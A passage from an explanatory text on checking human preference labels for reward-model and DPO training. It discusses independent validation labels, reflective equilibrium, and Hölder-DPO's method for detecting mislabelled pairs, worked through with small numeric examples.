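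### Labels with independent errors

Where people can check the answer, a developer can avoid this circularity by using validation labels whose errors differ from those in the training labels, even if they are no more accurate. In the 70/30 example, suppose that experts label the validation set but get a random 30% of the pairs wrong, the same error rate as the hurried raters. The experts mark the longer answer as better in 58% of the pairs. Dropping the first ten "shorter is better" pairs now raises the validation loss from 0.713 to 0.777, so the developer keeps those pairs.

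Random errors in the experts' labels still do some damage. Validating against those labels would eventually lead to dropping "longer is better" pairs until the model's probability fell to 0.58, which would raise the loss on correct labels from 0.611 to 0.642. The loop would stop there, but the loss has no upper limit when the model labels its own validation set.

A partly independent validation set also helps. If experts correctly label a representative half of the pairs and the model labels the rest, the loop stops after two rounds, because the third would raise the validation loss from 0.423 to 0.429.

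Evidence from LLM judges supports this reply. Li and colleagues tried several corrections on human-labelled pairs. Adding instructions to the judge's prompt didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set cut its bias from 17.8 to 7.3. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama judges strongly favoured their own summaries at first, and fine-tuning on human-written data reduced this preference more than fine-tuning on model-written data.

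Later outcomes can be an even better measure than expert judgment, because whether a code change caused a failure or a forecast came true doesn't depend on which answer sounded more convincing. However, outcomes can take months to arrive, and a lot of feedback, such as a judgment about tact, can never be checked against one.

It is also easy to overestimate how independent two teams' errors are. A second team that works from the same guidelines under the same time pressure will probably make many of the same mistakes. A developer can check by having a slow, careful judge review a few hundred pairs that both teams have labelled. If the first team is wrong on 30% of the pairs and the second on 10%, both should be wrong on about 3% if their errors are independent. If both are wrong on closer to 10%, the first team also makes almost all of the second team's errors.

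### Adjusting judgments to one another

A more philosophical reply is that circular reasoning can be legitimate. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people can justify moral views by moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising either when they conflict. The aim is what he called reflective equilibrium, in which principles and judgments support one another and no outside test confirms the result.

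Teams of raters do something similar when they discuss a disputed example, revise the guidelines and relabel earlier examples to match. For questions of value, the view people would hold after this kind of reflection may be the best available standard. If so, it would be unreasonable to reject a validation set just because it came from the same people as the training data.

The keep-or-drop loop is a poor version of this process, though, because it never revises the validation labels. When a training label conflicts with them, the loop drops it without anyone checking which is wrong. In the three-round example, the loop dropped 21 correct labels this way, and they were the only evidence that the model's own judgments needed to change.

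A developer could get closer to reflective equilibrium by treating a low influence score as a sign that the training label conflicts with the validation data. The score is a sum over validation pairs, so the developer can find the pairs that lowered it most. People could then review those pairs alongside the training label and change whichever was wrong. This would work best for disagreements about values or standards. Coherence is much weaker evidence about facts, because a group's beliefs about the diamond can be consistent and still all be false.

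### Scoring feedback without a validation set

A developer could also try to avoid this circularity by not using a validation set. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO that learns to ignore suspicious labels and then identifies them.

Ordinary DPO takes its largest steps on the pairs whose labels the model most strongly contradicts, including mislabelled ones. Hölder-DPO multiplies the influence of a mislabelled pair by an extra factor of σ(m)^γ, where m is the implicit reward margin and γ is a constant, set to 2 by default. At m = −4, σ(m) is 0.018, so the factor is about 0.0003 and the pair hardly affects training. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this influence shrinks to zero as the contradiction grows. They also prove that none of the existing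 DPO variants they examined have this property.

To find bad labels, they train the model with the new loss and then compute σ(m) for every pair as an estimate of how likely the label is to be clean. They also estimate the share of bad labels. With the values of σ(m) rescaled to add up to 1 and written s₁ to s_N, the estimate is

1 − (average of sᵢ^γ) / (sum of sᵢ^(1+γ)).

If 75 of 100 pairs have the same nonzero value and the other 25 have a value of zero, the result is 0.25. The method then flags that share of the pairs, starting with the lowest values.

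The detection method worked well on randomly flipped labels. On pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, 93% of the pairs it flagged were wrong, although it estimated that only 24% of the labels were bad. On a cleaned-up version of Anthropic-HH, detection was nearly perfect. On the original Anthropic-HH, it estimated that about 25% of the labels were bad, and removing them improved the results of every training method tested, as judged by GPT-4.

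The 25% figure agrees with earlier estimates, but it may include a lot of legitimate disagreement. When the researchers read some of the removed pairs, they often found harmful requests where both answers gave the requested information. Such pairs may have no correct label, as in the sample that Yeh and colleagues studied.

The method assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong, because the loss uses the majority to determine which labels to treat as correct. It also assumes that the model can fit the clean labels exactly and then assigns very low probability to flipped labels.

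The one-parameter reward model shows what can happen when it can't fit them. Let p be the probability that it gives the longer answer, and suppose that all 100 labels are correct, with 70 in favour of the longer answer. With γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss simplifies to

−0.3 − 0.4 · (3p² − 2p³),

which is lowest at p = 1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that the longer answer is better. The 30 "shorter is better" pairs end up with values near zero, so the method estimates that 30% of the labels are bad and flags all 30 of them, although every one is correct.

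Now suppose the hurried raters label the same pairs and always choose the longer answer, so that 30 labels really are wrong. The model again moves towards p = 1, but now every label agrees with it. All the pairs have the same value, the estimated share of bad labels is zero, and the method flags nothing. With a larger model that could fit the 30 correct labels, the method would stop flagging them, but it would still miss the hurried raters' 30 errors, because the model could learn the rule behind them perfectly.
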